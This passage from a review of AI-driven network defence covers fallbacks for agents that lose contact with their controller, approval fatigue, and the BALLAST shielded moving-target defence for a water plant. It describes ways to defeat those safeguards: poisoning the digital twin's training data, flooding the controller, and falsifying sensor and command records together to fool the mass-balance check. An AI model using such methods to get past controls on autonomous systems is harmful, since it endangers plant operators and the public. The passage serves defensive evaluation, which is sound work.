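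Approvers also get tired. Vallabhaneni and colleagues put the number of alerts in a typical security centre at 10,000 to 100,000 a day. If 1% of 100,000 alerts led to approval requests and each took a minute, the requests would take almost 17 hours a day. People under that pressure are likely to approve commands without reading them, so operators should require approval only for the few actions that are hard to undo.

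### Losing contact with the controller

If the controllers stop responding or cannot agree, each executor needs a local fallback. The controller can send a signed message in every 30-second cycle, and an executor that misses three in a row can switch to a fixed set of rules. Kott and colleagues would go further and put a complete agent on each vehicle or ship, because an enemy may jam its radio.

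A company can usually choose something simpler, but a crude fallback can do more harm than having no fallback, as the hand-written rule did in the Swedish range. A cautious fallback would keep existing isolations in place, block known malicious files and protect a short list of essential servers, without isolating anything new. SENTINEL-RL's kill switch leaves only logging running, so the operator would need other tools to respond.

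Attackers may cut the connection deliberately, so the operator should test the fallback against an intruder who knows its rules. When the connection returns, an executor should check the controller's attestation again before obeying it, and the controller should collect the executors' records of what they blocked during the outage.

The table compares the evidence for the designs discussed so far.

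| Design | Limit on the controller | Evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-MADF, by Zhang and colleagues | Permitted sequences of actions; a person decides when policies disagree | Detection results on recorded traffic | Excludes compromise of the defence software |
| Agentic-ZTA, by Roy and colleagues | Several agents must agree to grant access | Accuracy on access requests in a testbed | One orchestrator issues the decision |
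| SENTINEL-RL, by Vallabhaneni and colleagues | Reversible actions first; human approval for drastic ones | Detection on recorded logins; time to a recommendation | No results for undo scripts, simulated network or kill switch |
| Kubernetes framework, by Podala Narasimha | Rules on arguments; budgets; approval | Paper assessment only | No measurements |

### BALLAST: a learned defence with a shield

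*BALLAST* (Mogollon-Gutierrez, Homaei and colleagues, 2026) tested a shield much more thoroughly, though only in emulation. Its learned controller changes the network addresses of machines in a water-treatment plant so that an attacker's map of the network goes out of date. Badly timed changes can delay commands to pumps and valves, so the defence could disturb the plant.

The policy can only set the target time between address changes, from 120 to 600 seconds, and choose whether machines may move anywhere in the address pool or must stay within their own subnet. A corrupted policy could make the addresses easier to predict, but it has no command for switching off a pump.

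Before each change, a second neural network, called the digital twin, forecasts the plant's condition over the next 10 seconds. The shield allows the change only if the forecast stays within safe limits by a set margin. For one tank, the limits are 500 and 800 millimetres of water. The margin, which combines a fixed guard band with the twin's usual forecasting error, narrows the permitted range to about 541 to 759 millimetres. The shield also rejects forecasts that the pumps could not physically produce, and any change that would take more than 50 milliseconds to install. After a rejection, the current addresses stay in place for another interval. The shield rejected about 10% of the trained policy's proposals.

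The test plant was a simulator based on SWaT, a water-treatment testbed, and the twin was trained on SWaT's 2015 records. A violation was a tank level or water acidity outside its limits in two consecutive one-second readings. The table gives totals for 50 half-hour runs. RL-MTD is a similar learned defence without a twin.

| | Violations | Packets lost | Attacker's scans that found a machine |
|---|---|---|---|
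| Fixed addresses | 0 | 0.00% | 99.5% |
| RL-MTD | 5 | 5.90% | 12.4% |
| BALLAST without its shield | 8 | 7.20% | Not reported |
| BALLAST | 0 | 0.08% | 14.8% |

BALLAST therefore hid the machines slightly less well than RL-MTD but disturbed the plant far less. Much of the reduction in lost packets came from keeping the old addresses active for about 16 milliseconds after each change, so that messages already on their way could arrive.

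Zero violations in 50 runs is consistent with a violation probability as high as 5.8% per run, the upper bound that Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues report. At that probability, the chance of 50 clean runs would be (1 − 0.058)^50, or about 5%. A rate that high would mean a violation in almost three of the 48 half-hours in a day. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean runs. The difference from RL-MTD's five violations also falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.056).

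It is also unclear whether the shield needs a neural network. An address change disturbs traffic for tens of milliseconds, while the water level changes over minutes. Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues acknowledge that a rule checking whether the plant is currently near its target might work almost as well, but they did not test one. Replacing the network with such a rule would remove the twin's weights from the trusted computing base.

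That trusted computing base consists of the software-defined network controller and the twin's weights, which a TPM is supposed to check at start-up. The attacker may control machines on the network, inject or replay traffic, and poison up to 10% of the plant records used for retraining, but may not alter the controller's code or the attested weights. The TPM check appears to be an assumption, because the description of the implementation covers the processors, software and training in detail but includes no TPM, measurement procedure or attestation test. Even a working check would accept a poisoned twin if the operator had approved its new weights after retraining.

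Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues also tested three attacks on the defence itself.

| Attack | What counted as success | Success without the countermeasure | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning the pattern of changes | Predicting the next set of addresses | 45.2% | 8.3% |
| Poisoning 10% of the twin's training data | The twin approved a change that took the plant outside its limits | 78.5% | 12.1% |
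| Flooding the controller with messages | The controller missed its deadline for changing addresses | 89.2% | 18.7% |

Each row comes from 100 trials, yet the percentages are not whole numbers. A trial may have included several attempts, but the paper does not explain the count, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

The countermeasure to poisoning compares the twin and the sensors with a simple physical law: the water in a tank must change by what flows in minus what flows out. The size of the mismatch is

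r = |change in volume − inflow + outflow|

Suppose the inlet valve supplies 2.5 cubic metres an hour and the pump removes 1.8, so the volume should rise by 0.7. If the sensors and the twin both report a rise of 0.2, r is 0.5. This exceeds the threshold of 0.35, so the system keeps its current addresses and alerts an operator. A second rule raises the alarm if the twin's values suddenly diverge from the sensor readings while the water balance still holds, which suggests that the twin is wrong.

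The protection does not cover a coordinated attack that falsifies both the sensor readings and the command records. In the same example, the attacker could report that the pump is off and the volume is rising by 2.5. The mismatch would then be |2.5 − 2.5 + 0| = 0, even though the pump is running. Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues place this attack outside their threat model because it requires detailed access to the plant's records and control logic. An administrator or a well-placed intruder could have that access. The researchers suggest further checks, such as comparing the water level with a total calculated from the flow meters, but did not build them.

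The countermeasure to flooding limits each source to 1,000 messages a second and temporarily blocks sources that keep exceeding the limit. The controller overloads at around 10,000 messages a second, so ten machines each staying just within the limit could together reach that level. Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues accept that withstanding a well-resourced attacker would probably require spreading the controller over several machines.

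If a deadline is missed or the shield rejects a change, the addresses stay the same. This fallback is safe for the plant but helps the attacker, who wants the addresses not to change. An attacker who can repeatedly cause alarms or overload the controller may therefore switch off the defence without breaking the shield. Equipment wear can also weaken the defence. When the researchers made the twin's model of a pump and valve increasingly inaccurate, the shield blocked more changes and the share of scans detected fell from 94.2% to 78.3%. The most inaccurate version also allowed five violations in 50 runs.

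Real switches may behave worse than the emulated ones. An earlier study of six commercial switch models, cited by Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues, found that some confirm a new rule up to 400 milliseconds before it takes effect, and occasionally much earlier, so the shield would rely on a change that had not yet happened. Two of the six also slowed to 12–30 rule updates a second when they held a low-priority rule, and BALLAST's method of keeping old addresses requires such a rule. The researchers are preparing tests with industrial controllers and switches and expect preliminary results in early 2027.
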